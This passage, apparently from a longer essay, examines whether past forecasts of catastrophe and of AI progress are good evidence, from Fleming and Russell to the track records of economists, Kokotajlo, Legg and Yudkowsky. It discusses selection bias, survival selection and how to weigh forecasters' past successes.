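Even if Fleming was warning of a world in which penicillin often fails, rather than of a few resistant strains, that too came quickly in at least one place. Orsini and colleagues recount that the bacteriologist Mary Barber, at Hammersmith Hospital in London, found that 12.5 percent of staphylococcus strains from patients were resistant in April 1946, 38 percent in June 1947 and 59 percent in 1948. She thought the increase came from a few resistant strains spreading through the hospital, and later found that nurses carried such strains in their noses. In Fleming's example, a man treats his own sore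 throat with too little penicillin and infects his wife. Fleming was right that resistance would become a serious problem, but he was describing a trend that had already begun, and he did not foresee how it spread at Hammersmith.

### What does a shortage of cases show?

A case can score well in the survey whether or not the forecast was right, so the scores don't measure the accuracy of foresight. Patterson, a geochemist, correctly worked out that lead from petrol was polluting the environment, but he scored only 3.74 because the problem already existed. *The Population Bomb* scored 5.99. Because "prescient" usually describes someone who turned out to be right, a reader who sees only the ranking could easily assume that a high score means an accurate forecast.

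Even if researchers counted only precautions against dangers that did arrive, a small number would not show that people forecast badly. Suppose people make 1,000 forecasts of distant dangers. The number of precautions against real dangers depends on how many forecasts come true and on how many forecasters act. These two possibilities give the same number:

| | 40% of forecasts come true, 5% of forecasters act | 5% of forecasts come true, 40% of forecasters act |
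|---|---|---|
| Precautions against dangers that arrived | 20 | 20 |
| Precautions against dangers that never arrived | 30 | 380 |

A search that turns up one in ten of the cases in the first row finds two either way. Readers can judge whether the forecasters were any good only from the second row, and people are most likely to forget those cases.

People who foresee a danger well may also have good reasons not to take the kind of action that AI Impacts was looking for. Programmers could fix the year 2000 problem without starting decades early. Some of the most sensible responses to a correct forecast would score badly, because a forecaster who persuades other scientists loses points on scientific concern, and one who chooses a precaution with other benefits loses points on specificity.

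The shortage of cases matters more to people planning such precautions now, because they have few precedents to learn from, and Szilard's patent is not an encouraging one. AI Impacts asked whether such efforts are rare or usually fail, and that question remains open. To answer it, researchers would need a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as every proposal for guarding against a distant danger that one government department received in a given year.

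## Do sceptics select their examples too?

Muehlhauser complains that both sides pick their examples by the outcome. His complaint applies in particular to the list of experts who wrongly called an invention impossible and the list of warnings about new technology that did not come true.

### Experts who said "impossible"

Lists of mistaken experts usually include Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power, and the physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who dismissed flying machines. If experts call 500 proposed inventions impossible and are right about 490 of them, someone can still collect ten true stories of their mistakes, even though they were right 98 percent of the time.

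Some of the quotations are doubtful as well. Kelvin's best-known line, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, has no known source in his writings. He is still a fair example, because he held roughly that view. In 1896 he declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any air travel except ballooning, and in 1902 he told an American newspaper that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success. He probably never said that physics had nothing new left to discover, another famous line attributed to him. The American physicist Albert Michelson said something like it in 1894, and Kelvin gave a lecture in 1900 about two serious problems that physics had not solved.

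Newcomb was wrong, but people usually quote him without the condition he attached. He wrote in 1901 that a machine able to carry even one man wherever he liked would require discovering "some new metal or some new force". One of his reasons was that a machine twice as long, wide and high has four times the wing area but eight times the weight. This is true of an exact scaled-up copy, but engineers could build a light frame and use a petrol engine. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, he suggested that flight might be a problem people could never solve.

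Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away, but the source is a speech Wright gave in 1908. Wright was telling a self-deprecating story seven years after the prediction, when he knew the outcome. His account may well be accurate, but it is weaker evidence than a letter from 1901 would be.

### Andreessen, LeCun and the false alarms

Two prominent critics of AI fears have cited past fears about technology that turned out to be wrong. Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in technology companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, and gave electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. As evidence, he cited Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper cuttings about the supposed dangers of new inventions.

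Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended the same website in 2024. "Electricity was going to kill everyone at some point," he said, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said people had feared trains because "you can't breathe past 50 kilometers an hour", and called such fears "knee-jerk reactions". In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that AI was unlike earlier technologies because it could design better versions of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

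Critics object that a list of false alarms can't show how often warnings are wrong. People kept printing, trains and electric light because they proved worth having. Warnings about leaded petrol, asbestos and passenger airships were correct, so they don't appear on the list. Anyone who applies the list to AI is assuming that AI belongs with the technologies that turned out well, which is the point in dispute. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people were in Pessimists Archive.

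The same objection applies to anyone who lists only airships and asbestos and concludes that AI will be a disaster.

This criticism leaves out some of what both men said. Andreessen accepted that many new technologies have had bad results, and that a panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". Separately, he argued that a machine has no wish to kill anyone. In an interview with Griffiths (2023) before the Toronto debate, LeCun named technologies that people had given up as too dangerous, including nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft. His examples were therefore not all safe, but engineers abandoned these projects before they could do much harm, which supports his view that people stop in time. Leaded petrol would have counted against that view, because companies sold it for decades after scientists warned that it was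 poisonous.

LeCun's favourite comparison, the jet engine, has a similar weakness. He argues that engineers made jet engines extremely reliable through decades of gradual improvement, without first discovering a general theory of safety, and that they will do the same with AI. But engineers could learn from jet engine failures because plenty of people were still alive to investigate them. The two sides disagree about whether that would be true after a failure of advanced AI, and the history of jet engines can't settle the question.

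### Were the alarms false?

Some of the alarms on these lists were at least partly right. LeCun has also compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 replies that coffee houses did help to spread revolution, as rulers had feared, and that machines did put textile workers out of work. LeCun's own account of the printing press includes a correct warning. The Catholic Church feared losing control of religious teaching, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that printing led to the Protestant movement and 200 years of religious conflict. He thinks printing was well worth it, and few people would disagree, but a warning can be correct about a harm even when the benefits outweigh it.

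People have exaggerated other alarms in retelling them. Some Victorian doctors thought that the shaking and speed of trains could drive passengers mad, but there is no sign that any serious group expected railways to end the world. People usually attribute the claim about breathing to the science writer Dionysius Lardner, but they seldom cite where he made it. New Yorkers who feared electricity in 1889 had good reason, since overhead wires were killing people in the street. They wanted the companies to bury the wires.

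A warning can also look false because people acted on it. *On AI Doom*, a 2026 essay, puts the cost of repairing computers before the year 2000 at $300–600 billion, and argues that many systems would otherwise have failed. This defence is easy to abuse, because anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say the warning prevented it. One check is to see what happened to those who ignored the warning. Many small businesses and some countries did little about the year 2000 problem and still had few serious failures, which suggests that the repairs prevented some trouble but the worst forecasts were exaggerated.

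### The best defence of the false-alarm argument

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, paraphrases the weakest version of the argument as "I can think of one thing that didn't happen, therefore nothing happens". He says he has repeatedly tried and failed to find a stronger version.

A stronger version of the sceptics' argument depends on a complete list of past predictions. *On AI Doom* concedes that if every generation had expected the end of the world, and had reasoned about it well, it would be sensible to discount the present generation's fears even if they sounded convincing. An argument that persuades people in every age, whatever the facts, is weak evidence about the facts. Anyone who accepts that the failed prediction of Vulcan is a reason to check how similar arguments have fared should accept this too.

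A long run of false alarms is stronger evidence than a short one. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next warning is correct by adding one to the number of correct warnings and dividing by the total number of warnings plus two. If 100 comparable warnings had all been false, the estimate would be 1 in 102, or about 1 percent, compared with 1 in 4 if there had been only two.

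*On AI Doom* then goes through the record to see how many warnings of human extinction had serious scientific support:

| Fear | Did specialists take extinction seriously? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere | Yes, until they calculated that it would not | It did not |
| Nuclear war | Yes, during the Cold War | No such war so far, but some close calls |
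| Recombinant DNA | Hardly, though they feared serious accidents | Almost no harm |
| The year 2000 problem | No | Few failures, after expensive repairs |
| Black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator | No | None |
| Runaway global warming | Most did not | Warming continues, but few experts expect it to cause extinction |

The essay concludes that only nuclear weapons are comparable with AI, because many experts feared them for a long time. On a generous count that makes two false alarms, one about the atmosphere and one about war, though the danger of war remains. One writer compiled the list, and a harder search might find more. But a sceptic who uses the long version of the argument needs dozens of well-supported warnings of extinction, and neither Andreessen nor LeCun has produced them. The hundreds of cuttings in Pessimists Archive are a fair reason to distrust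 the next newspaper scare about a new product, but such scares are a different reference class from expert warnings of extinction.

### When nobody is left to keep the record

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it. People who look back over such forecasts will therefore find only misses, however dangerous the past was. This is *survival selection*, the form of survivorship bias that arises when the outcome determines whether anyone is left to observe it.

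Philosophers disagree about what people can conclude from having survived. Suppose someone in 1900 thinks two theories are equally likely. One gives humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving the century, and the other gives it a 99 percent chance. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, a person in 2000 should assign the safer theory a probability of 66 percent (0.99 divided by 1.49). Some people object that anyone asking in 2000 was bound to find that humanity had survived, so the probability should stay at 50 percent.

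A well-known story about a firing squad supports the first answer. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he is unharmed. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Critics of the comparison reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas people born after a catastrophe was avoided would never have existed if it had happened.

Even if survivors shouldn't count their own survival as evidence against a forecast, this excuses few of the failed forecasts in the record, because most were about disasters that would have left witnesses. The year 2000 problem and the famines in *The Population Bomb* would have left billions of people alive. Szilard's 1962 forecast was of an all-out war, which many people outside the warring countries would probably have survived. The excuse also applies equally to a preacher who announces a date for the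 end of the world and a physicist with a calculation, so it can remove evidence against a forecast but can't supply any in its favour.

Survivors can sometimes judge an extinction forecast without relying on their survival. Physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. Anyone can check that argument today, and it would be just as sound if nobody had ever detonated a bomb.

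### Bertrand Russell's three possibilities

Early in the Cold War the philosopher Bertrand Russell made a forecast that allows a better test. He wrote that before the end of the century, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen:

1. Human life would come to an end.
2. A catastrophe would kill much of the world's population and the rest would return to barbarism.
3. A single government with a monopoly of the major weapons would unite the world.

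Nobody could have recorded the first outcome, and perhaps nobody would have kept Russell's essays after the second. But people could easily have seen the third, a world government. If his list had been complete, anyone reading him in 2000 would have been living under one. They were not, so the forecast was wrong, and survival selection can't explain that away.

However, judging Russell only from a future with survivors can make him look worse than he was. If the century could have gone 100 ways from the day he wrote, with 60 ending in extinction, 20 in barbarism or world government, and 20 in something else, he would have been right in 80 of them. But he would have been right in only half of the 40 with survivors. A reader in 2000 who finds that he was wrong can conclude that there was at least one way out he had not listed, but not that the danger was imaginary.

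Several governments kept their nuclear weapons and avoided using them against one another, helped by treaties, fear and some luck. Like Millikan, Russell needed a complete list of the possibilities and did not have one. He was a founder of modern logic, and his argument would have sounded strong to most readers. His forecast should therefore count as a miss in any record of well-argued forecasts of catastrophe, alongside the false alarms that sceptics prefer to cite, most of which are much easier to ridicule.

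### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

Another sceptical argument is that the predicted event still hasn't happened after many years. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better machine, and so on, in a runaway process called an intelligence explosion. El Louadi (2025) observes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years later there had been "exactly zero instances" of it, and argues that this should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

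The count avoids one fault of the false-alarm lists, because he did not pick sixty good years out of a longer period. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, which was a clear miss.

We can learn much less from the sixty years about Good's main claim, which was conditional. He said what would happen *if* people built a machine more intelligent than themselves, and by 2025 nobody had. Szilard's claim about what would follow if some process multiplied neutrons likewise went untested from 1934 to 1938. In November 1938, a month before Hahn and Strassmann found evidence of fission, a sceptic could have pointed to 35 years of atomic energy forecasts without a power station. This is one case chosen for its outcome, so it shows only that a long wait can end suddenly.

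As a rough calculation, suppose a reader in 1965 thought there was a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion was possible and, if so, that it was equally likely to start at any time in the next 120 years. After sixty years without one, the reader should lower the 50 percent to 33 percent. A reader who had expected nothing to happen until machines could do research would hardly change their mind, because machines could not do research until recently.

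El Louadi also gives more direct evidence. He reports that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But the maximum score on MMLU is 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. His better evidence is that the models' errors in predicting text (their "loss") had fallen smoothly as developers used more computing power, with no sign of the acceleration that self-improvement should cause.

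Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems have begun to help with AI research. In setting out the case for rapid progress, *On AI Doom* says that coding agents can often run experiments from start to finish, and that this is probably speeding up small improvements to models.

That is far short of the process Good described. El Louadi points out that people, not models, conceived every major advance in model design from 2023 to 2025, and an agent that runs experiments does not change this if people still supply the ideas. But years in which machines did none of the research are weak evidence of what will happen once they do much of it.

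LeCun accepts a limited form of self-improvement. In a 2026 talk at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that AI systems can invent new things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He said self-improvement hardly applies anywhere else. That exception is large, because much of AI research is coding and mathematics. Choosing which experiments to run is harder to check automatically, so he may be right that progress will be slower in that part of the research.

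LeCun also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that for 12 or 15 years people had been saying human-level AI was just around the corner, and had been "systematically wrong". He named none of them. A complete list of dated forecasts would be good evidence about how far to trust such dates, but weaker evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive at all, since someone who says "next year" every year for 15 years will be wrong at least 14 times even if the last forecast is correct.

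Sceptics make forecasts too, and these belong in a track record. LeCun still calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In June 2023 he told Griffiths that he expected the kind of language model behind ChatGPT to disappear within five years, because more controllable systems would replace it. Such models still dominated the field three and a half years later, though his forecast has until June 2028 to come true.

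## Should someone who was right once be trusted again?

People usually mention a forecaster's past success to persuade someone to believe the next forecast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems escape human control within a few years, for example, lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it, in a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Economic forecasts are a good test of whether past success is a reason for trust, because many economists answer the same questions repeatedly and their misses stay on record.

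### Famous hits and poor averages

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) examines whether people who correctly call extreme events are better forecasters overall. It uses a Wall Street Journal survey in which about 50 economists gave forecasts every six months. According to *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011), the study covered the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast.

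Economists who called more of these outcomes correctly were less accurate in general. Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the analyst with the most correct calls, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the ranking for 2005 after raising his forecasts of growth and inflation, partly because a company had told him it could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had come 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

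Denrell and Fang explain this with a model of how people react to evidence. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a careful forecaster who sees a hint of one still expects something fairly ordinary. Someone who overreacts to hints will often forecast extremes and will sometimes be right. The results of their two laboratory experiments agreed with the model.

A small example shows how the same people can collect both the famous hits and the worst averages. Suppose inflation is 2 percent in 90 years out of 100 and 10 percent in the other ten, and that there are three kinds of forecaster:

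| Forecaster | Years in which they forecast 10 percent | Times they are right about it | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, and always says 2 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.8 points |
| Follows hunches unrelated to inflation | 40 | 4 | 3.4 points |
| Well informed | 8 | 6 | 0.5 points |

Suppose that 50 of 100 economists are cautious, 45 follow hunches and 5 are well informed. When inflation reaches 10 percent, about 21 will have predicted it, 18 by hunch and 3 from good information. These 21 have an average error of 2.9 points over the long run, compared with 1.9 points for all 100. Picking an adviser from the 21 is therefore worse than picking an economist at random, even though it raises the chance of getting a well-informed one from 5 to 14 percent.

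A second correct prediction raises the chance that a forecaster is well informed only to 20 percent. Denrell likewise thinks that two successful bold predictions are still probably a fluke. False alarms are much more revealing. If an economist correctly predicted 10 percent inflation once and didn't predict it in any of ten ordinary years, the chance that they are well informed is 96 percent.

The example depends on how many bold forecasters are following hunches. If 45 of the economists were well informed and only five followed hunches, 27 of the 29 correct calls would come from well-informed people, and a correct call would be a good reason for trust. Denrell and Fang's data suggest that hunches dominated among these economists, but the data cover only three years and count fairly mild outcomes as extreme. If the average forecast for inflation was 2.5 percent, an outcome of 3 percent was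 enough. Their result is a warning about people who often make bold forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about someone who makes one bold forecast after working out a mechanism.

Success can be a poor guide to the next attempt even when it takes talent. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American music charts from 1980 to 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked at about 40th to 45th on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects, probably because they owed less to luck. But a top-20 act is presumably still more likely to have a hit than an unknown singer.

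### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

Bad forecasts can look good if people check them only when something extreme happens. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. Another also knew it but always exaggerated by adding 2.5, when the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. Over all the outcomes, the exaggerator's average error was 2.51, compared with 0.64 for the honest forecaster. Over the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the exaggerator did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

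Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate. If they predict a crash and it doesn't come, few people will check, but if it does, they will be famous. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends sorting forecasts by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. A reader would find every time someone said a crash was likely and count how often one followed.

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, became famous for warning in 2006 of a housing bust and a severe recession. Keohane lists some of Roubini's later mistakes, including his predictions in early 2009 that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600. Oil ended the year just under $80 and the index above 1,115. Keohane picked these forecasts because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often Roubini was wrong.

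FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) defends Roubini's 2006 speech because its arguments were good. Roubini had explained how a housing collapse would spread through the financial system, and it then did. That makes his correct forecast better evidence of understanding than Sohn's, since the price of jeans was a weak reason to expect inflation across the economy.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

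Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, owes much of his reputation to an earlier scenario. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT launched, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote the most plausible story he could for 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He said he fully expected the real world "to diverge quickly" from the story.

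Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", and then admits that this is not literally true. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the scenario with Kokotajlo year by year. Collier calls herself a moderate by instinct, and the accuracy of the scenario worried her. These are some of the forecasts they discussed:

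| Forecast in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue will cover training costs of over $100 million in 2023 | Right |
| By 2025, developers will care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering, often in groups | Largely right |
| AI assistants will come into their own in 2026 | Right |
| The United States will restrict China's access to chips in 2024 | Right, but it began in 2022 |
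| The chip shortage will ease by 2024 | Wrong, it got worse |
| No much bigger models will appear in 2024 | Wrong |
| AI systems will become agents partly by learning to play games such as Diplomacy | Right about agents, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research |
| AI propaganda and censorship will push political groups onto separate versions of the internet by 2026 | Wrong |
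| Hundreds of millions of people will talk to chatbots regularly in 2026 | Too low |

The first three predictions are impressive. Kokotajlo says he reached them by asking what the obvious next use of each technology would be, and that he was lucky to get the exact years right. His biggest miss was about politics. This fits the pattern in older records, where forecasters were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect society.

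Kokotajlo also told Collier that he had predicted no self-driving cars. He offered this as evidence that he had not been too optimistic about machines in the physical world. On a plain reading, that forecast was wrong, because Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged future critics of his judgement to produce a scenario of their own from the same year that was equally detailed and more accurate. This is partly fair, since someone who made no predictions can't have got any wrong. But readers can judge each of his claims against what informed people expected, even without a rival scenario. Thane (2025), a commenter on LessWrong, asked whether the best-informed AI enthusiasts of 2021 would have found the scenario a slightly boring default.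 If so, its success is evidence that this group was well informed, not that Kokotajlo forecast better than the rest of it. Some of the scenario did come from extending trends, including the growing size of models, as he told Collier.

Other forecasters of the period were often too cautious. In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt published predictions he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They expected the best AI system to score about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and it scored 50 percent. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 made a similar mistake when they predicted that AI would not manage simple Python programming until 2025, although it could probably do so already, according to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*. Kokotajlo did not answer these questions, so nobody can say by how much he would have beaten the others.

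When Collier asked how far his success should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years, he said, but more technological changes. He said the first scenario correctly predicted three: from programs that predict text to ones that write it, then to ones that reason in writing, and then to agents. If he had a 70 percent chance of getting each change right, given that he got the earlier ones right, he would have a 34 percent chance of getting three in a row and an 8 percent chance of getting seven. A forecaster can therefore deserve his reputation and still probably be wrong about a longer chain of events.

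The early results for *AI 2027* are mixed. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's forecasts for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The newsletter *AGI Forecasting* reported in 2026 that the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) had moved from 2027 to 2030.

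One critic has made forecasts for the same date. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Having rival forecasts in advance makes it much easier to judge who was right, though people may still disagree about what counts as scary or meaningful.

### Legg's date

Kokotajlo named Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, as among the people who had been most right. Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg predicted human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 Legg kept to his forecast, giving 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average.

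It is odd to call Legg's 2011 forecast right already, because 2028 has not arrived and he still speaks of human-level AI as something to come. The delay hardly counts against him either, because if the forecast is read as a probability curve starting in 2011, it gave human-level AI only about a 43 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026.

Two of his shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and both were too early, by years rather than decades. In 2009 he expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ calculations per second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first supercomputer officially confirmed at that speed appeared in 2022. In 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and the ability to solve simple problems, including new ones. No well-known system combined all of these by the end of 2019,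 though several came closer in the following years.

The wording has also changed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave even odds of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, by 2028. He expects full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In November 2026 he raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His date has held for 17 years if "human-level" in 2009 meant what he now calls minimal AGI, but it has slipped to the early 2030s if he meant full AGI.

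Legg's 2009 forecast put AI 16 to 19 years away, which was not unusual at the time. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the most common answer, from experts and non-experts alike, was 15 to 25 years away. If a few people in every decade say "about twenty years", some of them will look prescient whenever AI arrives. Unlike many of them, Legg kept the same date as it came closer, so he risked being plainly wrong.

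Legg was also far bolder than most researchers. Grace, who wrote the study of Szilard for MIRI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. About 740 of them took part in 2022, a 17 percent response rate according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Their combined forecast gave even odds of human-level machines by about 2060. But they were forecasting machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder than minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg will have been right, but that won't make the researchers' forecast wrong.

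Collier quoted a remark that "crazy bullish futurists" have been right about AI more often than sensible moderates. Kokotajlo agreed but acknowledged some exceptions, such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who he said had expected AGI by now. But Amodei's 2023 statement is so vague that it is hard to count as a miss. He said only that within two or three years AI "could" resemble a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation.

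### Yudkowsky's misses

Yudkowsky's admirers often cite how early he took the dangers of AI seriously. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argued that people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's very high estimate of the risk, and listed some of Yudkowsky's past forecasts as evidence.

Two of them are clear misses. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and probably to wipe out humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel considered other examples more debatable, including Yudkowsky's argument in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that a single project might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the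 world. Garfinkel thought that gradual progress since then, driven by growing computing power, counted against this argument.

Readers objected that Garfinkel had picked the failures and left out the successes. They were right that such a list can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The forecaster was also very young when he made the two clearest misses, and he later changed his mind about much of what he had written. But the list still helps a reader who has heard only about the successes. Both misses were confident forecasts, based on argument, that a technology would soon transform or end the world, so they are in much the same reference class as the forecaster's present warnings. A reader could reasonably leave them out because of his age only by also ignoring any early forecasts that turned out well.

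A later forecast allows a fairer comparison, because Yudkowsky and people who disagreed with him gave probabilities in advance for nearly the same event, a gold-medal result by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems achieved this in 2025. By early 2022, Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16 percent or more. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, said about 8 percent. Specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a figure close to Christiano's, and the superforecasters there said 2.3 percent.

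Everyone thought the event unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it about twice the probability that Christiano and the specialists did, and about seven times what the superforecasters did. A reader who began with equal trust in Yudkowsky and Christiano should now favour Yudkowsky's judgement on such questions by about two to one. That is a meaningful increase in trust from one correct forecast, but it is far too small to settle the separate question of whether AI will destroy humanity.

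### What would make a record informative?

To decide whether to trust a forecaster again, a reader needs a complete list of that person's forecasts, including the times they expected nothing unusual. In the inflation example, ten quiet years without a false alarm were much better evidence about an economist than a second famous hit. Kokotajlo's scenario is not his whole record, but it comes fairly close to such a list for AI from 2022 to 2026, because he published it all at once and cannot now drop the parts about propaganda.

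The list is far more useful if other people answered the same questions at the same time, as they did about the Mathematical Olympiad. It also needs a baseline, such as extending the trend, because in a period of steady growth a whole group of experts can look brilliant by predicting that the growth will continue.

The correct forecasts also have to be independent. Suppose that on each of five questions, a forecaster gives the right answer twice the probability that a rival does. If the questions are unrelated, the five results favour the forecaster by 32 to 1. If all five depend on whether AI improves quickly, they favour the forecaster by little more than 2 to 1, because they amount to one correct judgement.

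Much of the recent success of optimists about AI is of this second kind. Anyone who expected language models to keep improving as companies spent more on them would have been right about chatbots, revenue, assistants and examinations. Forecasts that progress would be slower than others expected would better test whether Kokotajlo has judgement as well as optimism. He made a few forecasts of limited progress, and most were wrong. Models got much bigger in 2024, driverless cars arrived, and far more people used chatbots than he had predicted.
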